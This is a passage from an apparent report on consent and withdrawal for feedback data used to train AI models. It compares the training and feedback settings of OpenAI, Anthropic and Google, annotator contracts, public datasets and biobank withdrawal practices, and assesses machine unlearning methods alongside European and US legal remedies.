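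An international working group has proposed a bigger change in the Research Data Alliance's *Guidance for Informed Consent in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommends dynamic consent as the most appropriate approach, provided that people get good information and that access to the data respects their privacy. But the group argues that a signature from every individual isn't always appropriate, and its description of dynamic consent allows several forms.

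PRIM&R's Big Data IRB Collaborative, a working group of ethics board professionals, is developing a worksheet for deciding whether secondary use of data for AI involves human subjects, which may provide more specific guidance.

### What binds a private laboratory

The Common Rule binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Nearly all American universities apply it to their research on human subjects, whoever pays, but a private AI laboratory that collects feedback with its own money does not have to. Even if both of Kaushik and colleagues' reforms became law, they would not affect most of the comparisons used to train commercial chatbots.

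A company can still come under review indirectly. If it works with a university, the university's board may need to approve the study. If it wants to publish in a Springer journal, it has to name the committee that approved or exempted any research on human subjects. In Europe, it has another reason to seek review, because under the data protection authorities' draft guidelines, following ethical standards helps a project qualify as scientific research. Some companies also have their own ethics committees, but a committee that answers to the company is less independent than one that can reject a study without consequences.

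A company that trains privately and publishes nothing can avoid all of these arrangements. Data protection law, employment law and its vendor agreements still apply, but they don't normally require an ethics board to approve the collection before it starts.

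## What people who give feedback are told today

A company that trains models privately seldom needs an ethics board to review its consent form, and most users are never given one. Their agreement is spread across terms of service, a privacy policy, several help pages and a switch in a settings menu. Paid annotators have a contract. Volunteers for public datasets usually get a form more like a biobank's, but they are agreeing to publication, after which nobody controls what happens to the data.

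### The training switch

People with personal ChatGPT accounts supply training data until they opt out. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that users can turn it off without losing their chat history. There are separate settings for voice mode and for the extra material that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can see in a user's programming environment, so someone who wants to opt out completely may have to find three settings. Even then, OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive work, because it says this training helps it guard against cyber misuse.

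In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations once a user has opted out. It makes no such promise about earlier conversations. Users can delete those, but OpenAI may keep any that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* tells users that if they turn training off, both their earlier chats and their new ones will be excluded from future training, though not from training runs already under way.

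Anthropic used to train on chats only if users enabled this, but its revised policy allowed training unless they disabled it (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms, after which they had to select a training setting to keep using Claude.

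Both descriptions are fair. The terms are worded as an opt-out, but a user who has to answer can't be signed up just because they never opened a menu. People at least notice a compulsory question, as they did the enrolment step in Mackenzie's Mission, although a lot still depends on which answer the pop-up makes easiest.

The new terms cover new and "resumed" chats. Suppose a woman told Claude about a dispute with her landlord in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic trained only on the chats of people who had opted in. In November she reopens the chat to add one line. If she has since allowed training, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* suggests that the company may use the entire conversation, apparently including what she wrote in the spring.

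Gemini users can't keep a long-term chat history while refusing to let Google train on their future chats. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the "Keep activity" setting controls both. If a user turns it off, Google stops training on their future chats but holds each one with their account for only 72 hours. OpenAI lets users keep their chat history and still refuse training. Google also warns that the setting doesn't control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

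Unlike consumers, business customers are excluded from training by default. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their commercial customers' data unless the customer agrees or somebody submits feedback. Organisations that use OpenAI's API can choose, for each project, whether to share feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or inputs and outputs. Companies probably get a finer choice than individuals for commercial rather than technical reasons, since they negotiate and many would refuse to buy a product that trained on their documents.

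### What a thumbs-up hands over

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rating a response can override a person's choice to opt out of training. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that the company *will* use the material for training. Google collects the feedback along with context that can include the last 24 hours of the person's chats, any files in them and any data from connected apps.

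If a man who has turned training off asks Gemini about months of bad sleep in the morning, then clicks thumbs-up on a recipe in a separate chat that afternoon, Google may collect the sleep conversation too. With ChatGPT or Claude, the messages about sleep would be collected with the feedback only if they were in the same conversation as the recipe. Anthropic says it doesn't combine feedback with a user's other conversations, and that it leaves out raw content from connected services unless it was copied into the chat.

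There is a reasonable argument for collecting the conversation along with the rating. Rating an answer is optional, and an engineer can't learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing what it was about. This justifies reading the conversation to understand the complaint, but it is a weaker reason for training later models on it, which the person had refused. A company could separate the two uses by adding a checkbox when someone rates an answer.

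Anthropic's terms are the most open-ended about how feedback may be used later. Users agree that the company may use their feedback "however we choose", without paying them. They also promise, as far as local law allows, to cover Anthropic's losses from legal claims arising out of that feedback. The help page lists a narrower set of uses: measuring how well the services work, doing research, studying user behaviour and training models. Mentioning user behaviour is useful because it warns people that they may be studied, as well as providing labels. It would be better still if the terms limited Anthropic to the uses on that list.

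Anthropic doesn't train on commercial data by default, but it may do so if someone explicitly reports feedback through the thumbs-up button. An employee who rates a summary of a confidential contract may make that conversation available for training when the employer thought it was excluded.

OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT's temporary chats, and Anthropic doesn't train on Claude's incognito chats. Google also excludes its temporary chats from training. These options are useful for people who know in advance that a conversation will be private, but people don't always know that when they start one.

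### Purposes and later models

The purposes companies state would cover almost any model they might build. OpenAI tells users that their content makes its models more accurate, better at solving their specific problems, more generally capable and safer. Google lists its purposes as maintaining and improving its services and developing new ones, including the generative models behind them. Anthropic's terms cover improving its services and developing other products.

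Anthropic has been the most direct about future models. When it changed its terms in 2025, it told users that their chats would help later versions of Claude get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. That is about as much as a developer can honestly say about abilities that don't exist yet. But it can say much more about its own policies, such as which products or customers it will never use the data for. Someone who is glad to help improve a coding assistant, but would object to helping build a companion chatbot for teenagers, can't tell from these stated purposes whether their chats could also be used for the chatbot.

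The clearest account of reuse is in a policy that Anthropic wrote mainly for people without accounts whose personal data may be in the training material, so few users have any reason to open it. It lists users' feedback among the sources and says that Anthropic may use the same material to train newer versions of its models. It also says that how long Anthropic keeps data depends partly on the needs of future versions and on how long existing models stay in service. These few sentences describe the problem of unforeseeable use better than anything in the consumer terms, and they are short enough to fit next to the thumbs-up button.

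OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and Anthropic's policy for non-users also allow personal data to be transferred to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy. 23andMe gave its customers a similar warning, and many asked for their data to be deleted once the possibility became real.

In Europe, none of this is consent in the legal sense. Under its policy, updated in August 2026, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on chats and feedback, so it does not need the user's permission. It relies on consent to show personalised ads. Google also relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with chats, but it relies on consent to use audio and recordings of live sessions to improve its services for everyone.

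### Who reads the chats, and for how long

People may read conversations that users think of as private. OpenAI says authorised staff and outside providers may look at content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve models. It also sends selected portions of content to outside providers for data annotation.

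Google says that reviewers, some of them employed by service providers, use people's chats to judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and to suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to the providers, but this doesn't remove names that users typed into the conversation. Google advises people not to enter anything confidential.

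Companies vary widely in how long they keep data. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. But if a reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and keeps feedback for five years either way. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. OpenAI's European policy gives no fixed period for training data, but lists factors that affect how long it is kept, such as the purpose and how sensitive the information is.

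A limit of three or five years is better than none, and it is more than many biobanks offer. But it applies to the stored conversation, not to models the company has already trained on it.

### What annotators learn about the client

Outlier, which Scale AI runs, is one of the largest platforms for this work. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its workers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct models in subjects such as coding, physics and mathematics. They are independent contractors, paid by the task. The campaign group noyb says there are more than 900,000 of them and that Scale AI's customers include Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government.

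A worker on a particular project may not know which customer the work is for. Annotation projects commonly go by code names, and the instructions explain how to judge an answer without explaining what the customer will build. Companies have a commercial reason for this secrecy, because a competitor can learn from the instructions what a developer is working on. But an annotator who objects to one of the customers needs the name to act on the objection. In May 2026, Scale AI announced that the US Department of War's AI office had raised the ceiling of its agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. This doesn't show that Outlier's workers rate answers for the military, but a worker who wanted to avoid doing so would have to find out whether a project was for the military.

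The platform's ownership can also change. People had joined Outlier when it was a neutral supplier to AI developers, but in June 2025 one of those developers, Meta, bought 49% of Scale AI, the company behind Outlier.

Annotation contracts usually transfer the worker's rights in all the finished work to the vendor, which passes them to the developer. In the United States, vendors have a reason to insist on this because contractors, unlike employees, generally own the copyright in what they write for work unless they sign it over. Copyright probably doesn't cover a click on the better of two answers, but it may well cover a written justification or an example answer.

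Such a transfer specifies who may use the work but not for what purpose. It normally has no end date, and it lets the developer train any number of later models without contacting the annotator again. Judged as consent, it is blanket consent, regardless of what purpose the project's instructions suggested.

Contractors can decline a task without breaking their contract, but a platform that chooses who works on each project doesn't have to invite them to the next one. Refusing on principle could therefore cost them pay from future projects as well as from that task, even if the contract contains no penalty.

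Prolific, a British platform through which universities and AI developers recruit paid participants, offers work as separate studies. People see a description, the pay and the expected time before they start. They can normally "return" a study they don't want to finish without harming their approval rating, though they usually give up the payment. This makes refusal much easier than on a platform that assigns people to long projects. But whoever runs a study writes its consent text, so what participants are asked to agree to may range from a single experiment to the right to keep and publish everything.

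### Three public datasets

PRISM, released in 2024 by a team led from the University of Oxford, shows a careful way to collect feedback. The team recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, paid them, and asked for informed consent. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. Then they talked to some of 21 models and rated the answers, producing about 8,000 conversations. The study aimed to learn how preferences differ between people, so participants knew that they were research subjects as well as a source of labels, unlike raters who judge a chatbot and later find out that they are being studied.

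PRISM's licence lets anyone reuse the text that participants wrote, including commercially, if they credit the source. It restricts the models' answers more tightly, to non-commercial use, because the companies behind the models had their own terms of use.

WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI and its academic partners published in the same year, offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their conversations. Users first had to accept an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm it in a second message. The corpus contains a million conversations, with hashed internet addresses and each user's country and state. Users often correct a model in their next message, so the chats can contain feedback even without formal ratings. Developers can also have other people compare new answers to the same prompts.

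The exchange was at least explicit, and anyone who disliked it could go to OpenAI's own website. People who wanted the stronger model and couldn't pay for it had less of a choice. WildChat first came with a licence from the institute that prohibited certain harmful uses. In June 2024 the institute replaced it with a standard open licence that requires little more than attribution, and applied the change to copies that people had already downloaded. Users had agreed to sharing, so this may have been within the words of their consent, but any who had been reassured by the original restrictions lost them.

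More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages in 35 languages for OpenAssistant, a 2023 project, hoping to create an open alternative to ChatGPT. The published collection has about 161,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings, under a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Many of these volunteers presumably cared more about the purpose of their work than most paid annotators do, but the licence also allows a company to train a closed model on it. Some volunteers will have accepted this as a downside of openness, and others may not have thought about it.

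### Which consent model each arrangement resembles

Settings that a user can change at any time don't quite amount to dynamic consent, because a user can have them without learning about new uses. Separate switches for voice, chats and code aren't quite tiers either, since they separate kinds of data rather than kinds of future use. For example, a user can keep her voice out of training but can't offer her chats for safety research alone.

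| Arrangement | Purpose given | Choice and time limit | Closest consent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats | Better, more capable and safer models | On unless turned off; no fixed period | Blanket, with an opt-out |
| ChatGPT ratings | The same | Overrides the opt-out; no fixed period | Blanket |
| Claude chats | Improving services and developing products | User must select a setting; up to 5 years | Nearly blanket, with an opt-out |
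| Claude ratings | Any use | Overrides the opt-out; 5 years | Nearly blanket |
| Gemini chats | Improving services and developing new ones | Turning it off shortens chat history; up to 3 years once reviewed | Nearly blanket, with an opt-out |
| Gemini feedback | The same | Overrides the opt-out; up to 3 years once reviewed | Nearly blanket |
| Data shared by OpenAI's business customers | Evaluating and training models | Off unless the organisation opts in, by project and kind of data | Partly tiered |
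| Typical annotation contract | Often only the task | Accept or lose the work; permanent transfer | Blanket |
| Prolific study | Set by whoever runs it | Accept or return each study | Specific to blanket |
| PRISM | Research on differences in preference | Consent before taking part; published | Broad at collection, blanket once published |
| WildChat | Collection, use and sharing of chats | Agree in exchange for access; published | Blanket |
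| OpenAssistant | Building an open assistant | Volunteer; published | Blanket once published |

The table calls consent "blanket", or "nearly blanket" where companies keep data for a fixed period, because the companies' terms hardly limit what a model trained on the data may do. Some companies promise not to sell chats, and some remove identifiers or delete data after a few years. These are real limits, but they concern how the companies handle the data. Data protection authorities can investigate, which is a form of oversight, but nobody independent checks each new training use against what users agreed to.

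An opt-out gives people more protection, but it doesn't turn blanket consent into broad consent, because those who stay have agreed to just as much as they would have without it.

By Mikkelsen and colleagues' standards, the companies do reasonably well on information. A persistent reader can find out who may see a chat, what a rating adds to it and, at two of the companies, roughly when the company will delete it. The companies do badly on values, because their stated purposes exclude so few uses. The difficulty of predicting future models only partly excuses this. The hospital network in the European regulators' draft guidelines couldn't predict its studies either, but it still gave patients a list of medical disciplines.

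Company research may become a separate category. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy has since July 2026 described the data the company collects from people who join its own studies, surveys and interviews. These people are closer to research volunteers than to users, and a company could fairly easily offer them a consent form that names a field of research, even if it thinks this is impractical for everyone who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

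### The disputes of 2026

Three sets of legal disputes in 2026 involve people who supply this data, but only one is clearly about consent to training.

On 27 October, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual Outlier workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) summarises the main charge, that Outlier tracks its workers. According to Rijo, noyb alleges that advertising and analytics tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on workers' devices while they worked, that workers had to pass repeated biometric identity checks, and that Scale AI never answered their requests for copies of their data. Scale AI told The Register that the claims are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent.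 No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo reported them.

None of the five complaints is about whether workers agreed to have later models trained on their answers. The reply does raise the familiar question of whether people who depend on a platform for income can freely consent. The complaint about access could also matter indirectly for training. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask are generally entitled to know the actual recipients of their personal data, not just the types of recipient. If the regulators make Scale AI answer, and if the ratings count as the workers' personal data, some workers might learn which developers received their ratings.

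According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI now tells users on its help page that authorised providers may see their content, and why. That doesn't answer the allegation, since a help page may not correct the impression users get from the product, and OpenAI keeps updating the page, so its current text doesn't prove what users could read when they typed. The case is relevant to training because reviewers' judgements can become training data, but a user could accept machine training on a chat and still object to a person reading it, or the other way round.

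The other proposed class action is about training itself. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports the allegation that OpenAI took large amounts of sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its language models on it. The May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the services are not for children under 13, that OpenAI doesn't knowingly collect their personal data, and that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian.

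Capacity to consent, seldom in doubt with adults, is a central question with children. A parent's permission to use ChatGPT is also different from permission to train on what the child writes. OpenAI lets a parent manage the training setting if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Unless OpenAI applies some protection that its help pages on training don't mention, a teenager with an unlinked account has the same default as an adult and has to know that the setting exists to refuse training.

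## Withdrawing after a model has been trained

People who discover a company's training setting or leave an annotation platform may also want to withdraw feedback they have already given. Biobanks have let donors withdraw for decades, within limits that many now state openly. An AI developer could copy most of their procedure, but deleting a person's data would not stop the developer from using a model already trained on that data.

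### What leaving a biobank means

UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) offers three levels of withdrawal. Under "no further contact", the biobank stops writing to the participant but keeps using their samples and collecting information from their health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting new information. Under "no further use", it destroys the samples and no longer lets researchers use the participant's data. The leaflet warns that the biobank may not be able to trace every sample remnant it has sent to laboratories, and that it can't remove data from completed analyses.

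According to *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014), the right to withdraw grew and then shrank. The Nuremberg Code let people end an experiment only once continuing seemed impossible to them. The Declaration of Helsinki dropped that condition and let them leave at any time without reprisal. By the early 2000s, some international guidance also let people have their stored samples destroyed. In 2009, guidelines for epidemiology required researchers to stop collecting new data from anyone who withdrew, but let them keep the data they already had if they had said at the start that they would. Melham and colleagues think this is realistic because nobody can undo a past use, so withdrawing from a biobank has to mean forbidding future ones.

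Biobanks differ on how withdrawal affects research already under way. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, deletes the person's data and destroys the samples, but lets current projects keep their de-identified copies so that its partners can rely on finishing their work. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* also rules out removing data from research that has started. UK Biobank has recently become stricter. According to its *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, the company running its research platform would enforce withdrawals inside researchers' projects from 1 April 2026. Researchers lose access to certain files that include the person who left, and regain it when they complete an update.

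This works because the researchers use the data on a platform somebody else controls. A developer could give outside researchers access to its comparisons in the same way instead of publishing them.

Even UK Biobank's stricter system doesn't clearly cover withdrawal after a model has been trained. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to keep a model they have trained on participants' data, and to share it if nobody could use it to retrieve or recreate individual records. They must also send the learned parameters to UK Biobank, which can pass them to other researchers. The policy has no rule for what happens to the model when a participant withdraws, so the model presumably stays in use, as a finished analysis would.

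### Where one annotator's comparisons end up

Suppose an annotator made 100 comparisons for a developer, wrote a short reason for each, and now wants to withdraw them all.

A developer can easily delete the raw data from an annotator who withdraws, as long as it can still tell which comparisons are hers. It must then deal with anything it calculated from her answers. NVIDIA, for example, would have to recalculate each averaged label from the other two judgements or drop the pair.

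Data left behind after a deletion can still reveal what was deleted. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI assistants that store both past conversations and summaries of them. When the testers deleted the conversations but kept the summaries, they could still extract, in the worst case, about a fifth of the secrets they had planted. When they deleted everything, they could extract none.

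The developer may also have given copies to a vendor, a university or another company. It can ask them to delete her comparisons, and a contract can oblige them to, but as Xu and colleagues point out, their confirmation doesn't prove that they did. If the dataset is openly licensed, the developer doesn't know whom to ask.

The reward model has no entry to delete for a rater who withdraws, because her comparisons only adjusted its parameters slightly, along with everyone else's. To remove their influence, the developer has to retrain all or part of the reward model or try to reverse those adjustments.

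The chatbot is one step further from her comparisons than the reward model, because it was trained only on the scores that the reward model gave its answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* that the usual removal methods don't work here, because they make a model less likely to produce a particular answer, and a comparison isn't an answer. Liu and colleagues therefore first train the reward model to give low probability to the unwanted comparisons, then tune the chatbot again with the new scores.

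This method was designed to repair bad answers caused by misleading comparisons, and it would serve a withdrawing annotator less well. The second round of tuning changes the chatbot's answers to the prompts where it did badly and deliberately keeps its other answers close to what they were. That is sensible for a repair, but it would preserve most of whatever else the annotator's comparisons had taught the chatbot.

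The last group is models that developers built from the chatbot's parameters or trained on its answers. Some may belong to companies that have never heard of the annotator. Each model would need to be retrained separately, and nobody has a full list of them.

### Retraining, and how shards make it cheaper

The most reliable way to remove a rater's influence from the reward model is to retrain it from its starting point without her comparisons. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Because training involves chance, the new model won't be identical to the one the developer would have had if she had never taken part, but it will be a fair sample of what training without her produces. However, the developer has to pay for a whole training run each time someone withdraws.

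*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, the best-known way to reduce the retraining needed when someone withdraws. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each in isolation. To score an answer, the developer runs all the models and combines their results. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the models whose shards held that person's data.

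Suppose a developer has 400,000 comparisons, 100 from each of 4,000 people, and divides them into 20 equal shards, with a separate model trained on each. If it keeps each person's comparisons together, every shard holds the work of 200 people, and one withdrawal means retraining one of the 20 models, which is 5% of the work of retraining the whole reward model.

If the developer instead assigns comparisons to shards at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of a person's 100 comparisons is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. One withdrawal then affects an average of 19.9 of the 20 shards, so sharding saves almost no retraining. The developer therefore has to plan for withdrawals before training.

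Keeping people together helps much less when many of them leave at once:

| People withdrawing together | Shards to retrain, one shard per person | Shards to retrain, scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.9 on average |
| 10 | about 8 | 20 |
| 40 (1% of contributors) | about 17 | 20 |
| 500 (one in eight, as at 23andMe) | 20 | 20 |

A developer that handles withdrawal requests in batches every few months might as well retrain the whole reward model each time. Sharding is most useful to a developer that promises to act on each request within days.

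The developer can reduce retraining further by cutting each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time, and saving a copy of the model before each addition. If all of a person's comparisons are in the seventh slice, retraining can start from the copy saved after the sixth. With ten slices, the formula in *Machine Unlearning* gives a best-case speedup of 5.5 times, which would reduce the retraining needed for one withdrawal in this example from 5% to just under 1%.

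The example assumes that one person judges each pair of answers, but several people judged each pair in NVIDIA's dataset. If those people's data belong in different shards, the pair doesn't clearly belong in any one of them. To avoid this, the developer would have to divide its annotators into fixed groups before collection and give each pair to a single group, which would make it harder to send each question to whoever knows most about it.

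Retraining the reward model without a contributor's feedback does not change a chatbot that the developer has already trained with the old reward model. To remove her influence from the chatbot as well, the developer would have to repeat the reinforcement learning and every later stage.

### What shards cost

The evidence for sharding comes mostly from small models. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that ten separate deletions from an image classifier took 80 to 100 hours with full retraining and about 15 hours with SISA. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 cut the retraining time for a classifier of short texts from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035 seconds, while its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. Accuracy tends to fall with more shards because each model learns from less data. The loss was small, but a reward model's task is harder than classifying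 short texts, and according to *Machine Unlearning*, harder tasks lose more accuracy.

Heavy withdrawal weakens a sharded system further. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports tests that deleted between 5% and 30% of the training data. A fully retrained model lost almost no accuracy, but the sharded one got steadily worse. Updating the sharded model also took about as long as full retraining when every shard needed updating.

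Sharding is harder with large language models because of their size. The review *SoK* (2026) notes that using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. For a reward model as large as NVIDIA's, 20 shards would mean 20 models of 72 billion parameters, and all of them would have to score every answer during training. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models for this kind of reason. That may be too pessimistic for reward models, since a developer could keep one large model fixed and train only a small set of extra parameters on each shard. This would allow exact removal of the comparisons, but not of anything the large model had learned earlier.

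### Approximate unlearning and the tests that undo it

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining altogether. The developer trains the finished model a little further, usually to make the unwanted examples less likely while keeping its behaviour on other examples much the same. This takes little compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the examples' influence has been removed, and the model may still retain information it no longer repeats.

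Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show that information a model appears to have forgotten can still be recovered. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise them. They then applied five approximate methods to make it forget some of these details. After one of the methods, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by choosing, at each step, the letter or digit to which the model gave the *lowest* probability. The method had moved the right answer to the bottom of the model's ranking, so anyone who knew to look there could recover it.

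This attack requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which anyone who downloads an open model has but an ordinary chatbot user doesn't. The 97% was the worst result rather than a typical one, but Hu and colleagues call their recovery methods far from optimal, so a better attack might recover more from the other four.

Exact unlearning can fail too, if somebody kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a set of texts, then trained them again without a tenth of those texts. They gave a hypothetical attacker the first half of each removed text and tested whether it could recover the rest word for word. In one experiment, the attacker succeeded with 0.4% of the texts using only the retrained model, 10.1% using only the old one, and 22.4% using both, because the differences between the models helped reveal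 what had been removed. Publishing the retrained model would therefore make the removed texts easier to recover for anyone who had saved the old one.

A third problem is that the same information may be in somebody else's data. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes removing a record from making its content unrecoverable. In one of its experiments, other documents also linked a secret to a trigger phrase, and those documents stayed in the training data. After unlearning, the model passed the standard check for the secret's removal, but the trigger phrase still produced the secret every time. Something similar could happen with feedback. If a user withdraws a chat about months of bad sleep that an annotator has quoted in a written justification, deleting the user's records leaves the quotation behind.

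Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, conclude that tests on a model can't show that information has been removed from the whole system, because stored copies and later updates can bring it back. They want developers to repeat the tests after each such change.

Most of these tests look for memorised text, so they are relevant to an annotator's written reasons and example answers. Her preferences are harder to check. The obvious test is to compare the altered reward model with one trained without her comparisons, but a developer that has the second model doesn't need the altered one. She also supplied only 0.025% of the comparisons in the example, so removing them may well change the model less than chance variation between two training runs would.

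### Erasure under European law

Under the GDPR, if a contributor withdraws consent and asks for her personal data to be erased, the organisation has to delete the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them, as the EDPB explains in its draft guidelines on research. Her withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. If the organisation relied on legitimate interest instead of consent, she has to object first, and it can refuse only by showing compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. If her objection succeeds, the organisation should normally erase the data as well.

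Researchers can refuse erasure when it would probably make their research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly. It is unlikely to apply to a project with many participants, and more likely to apply to one with few participants who each matter to the result, or to an ongoing study of changes over time. A laboratory with comparisons from 4,000 people would therefore have a weak case for refusing to delete one person's data. Its case would be better if she were one of a dozen speakers of a rare language. An organisation that expects to use the exception should tell participants beforehand.

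The right to erasure covers personal data, so it applies to a trained model only if the model contains some. European regulators have disagreed about whether models do. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, so people can't demand erasure from the model itself. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in an opinion that December, holding that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract people's data from it, or obtain the data through queries, by means they are reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data and, where justified, the model.

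The EDPB's approach fits the technical evidence better. Hu and colleagues' model would have passed a test that looked only at its answers to questions, but its parameters still contained the postcodes. A company that relies on approximate unlearning should expect a regulator to ask whether anyone has tried to recover the data from the model.

But the test probably doesn't help the annotator much. A reward model turns an answer into a number, and it is hard to see how anyone could work back from those numbers to her 100 choices. The reward model may therefore count as anonymous, in which case the company could delete her raw comparisons, keep the model and comply with the law. A chatbot trained directly on her example answers is less likely to count as anonymous, since it might repeat them. In both cases the result depends on whether the model could reveal something about her, not on whether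 she objects to what it does.

### American orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

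A year later, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy any algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its shops' face recognition system, along with products developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The requirement to tell third parties is the closest any of these orders comes to covering models trained on the data but held by others.

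An order like this avoids the technical difficulties because nobody has to separate one person's influence from another's. But the three companies had allegedly collected or used the data improperly. A contributor who was properly asked, agreed, and later changed her mind is in a different position, and she can't issue such an order herself. The cases, which all settled, are most relevant to broken promises. If a company told users it would use their ratings only to measure its current model and then trained new models on them, the FTC might well treat that as deception.

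### Whether stopping future use is enough

One argument for limiting withdrawal to future use is fairness to others. The annotator agreed to the earlier training, and the developer and its customers relied on her agreement, much as HUNT's partners rely on being able to finish their projects. Her contribution to the trained model is tiny, and removing it could cost as much as the original training. Wu and colleagues' experiment even suggests that publishing a retrained model could expose what she wanted removed.

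The weakest of these arguments is that her share of the data is too small to matter. One person among UK Biobank's 500,000 hardly ever changes a result either, yet it still honours withdrawals. People withdraw because they no longer want to be part of something, and they are entitled to do that without proving that leaving will change anything.

In contrast, *Can AI be Consentful?* argues that people can't meaningfully withdraw from a trained model. They consent at one moment, but their data keep influencing the model's outputs unless the developer retrains it completely. On this view, the comparison with a finished study is misleading because a study ends when the researchers publish it, whereas a chatbot uses what it learned from the annotator every time it answers someone.

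This difference is real but smaller than it seems. Biobank research also leads to things that stay in use, such as drugs and diagnostic tests, and nobody expects a hospital to stop prescribing a drug because one donor has left the biobank. The analogy with drugs is strongest for factual judgements, such as which of two programs runs correctly, since anyone competent would have given the same answer. It is less convincing for example answers that a contributor wrote in her own words, or for judgements that a developer wanted because they were hers.

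"Future use" is also ambiguous. Suppose the developer deletes the annotator's comparisons, then trains next year's chatbot with a reward model that was already trained on them. It has made no new use of her data in the narrow sense, but it is using what it learned from them for a new purpose after she asked it to stop. If withdrawal allows this, it does little more than remove her comparisons from the developer's files.

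A reasonable rule would treat each new training run as a new use, so the developer would have to replace the old reward model before training another chatbot. This is much cheaper than retraining finished chatbots. Developers replace reward models fairly often anyway, so many annotators would only have to wait for the next one. The rule would still let a developer start from an older chatbot's parameters, which carry some of the annotator's influence. Forbidding that too would probably mean rebuilding whole families of models for each person who left.

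This seems enough for someone who gave valid consent and later changed her mind. It isn't enough for someone the developer deceived or never asked, because the earlier use was also wrong, and the FTC's remedy makes more sense in that case. It also does little for an annotator who learns that a finished chatbot is doing something she finds abhorrent. Withdrawing will keep her work out of the next model, but the developer could have kept it out of this one only by telling her about the use, or ruling it out, before training began.

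## The consent models tested on one feedback collection

The consent models are easier to compare on a single case, and this one is invented. A company pays 4,000 annotators to make 100 comparisons each, which gives it 400,000. The annotators work from home through a data vendor, and most of them leave within a year or two. People inside the company then propose 12 new uses for the comparisons every year. Four of the proposals are:

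- training the successor to the company's general-purpose assistant, which will have abilities that nobody can list yet
- licensing the assistant to a defence ministry
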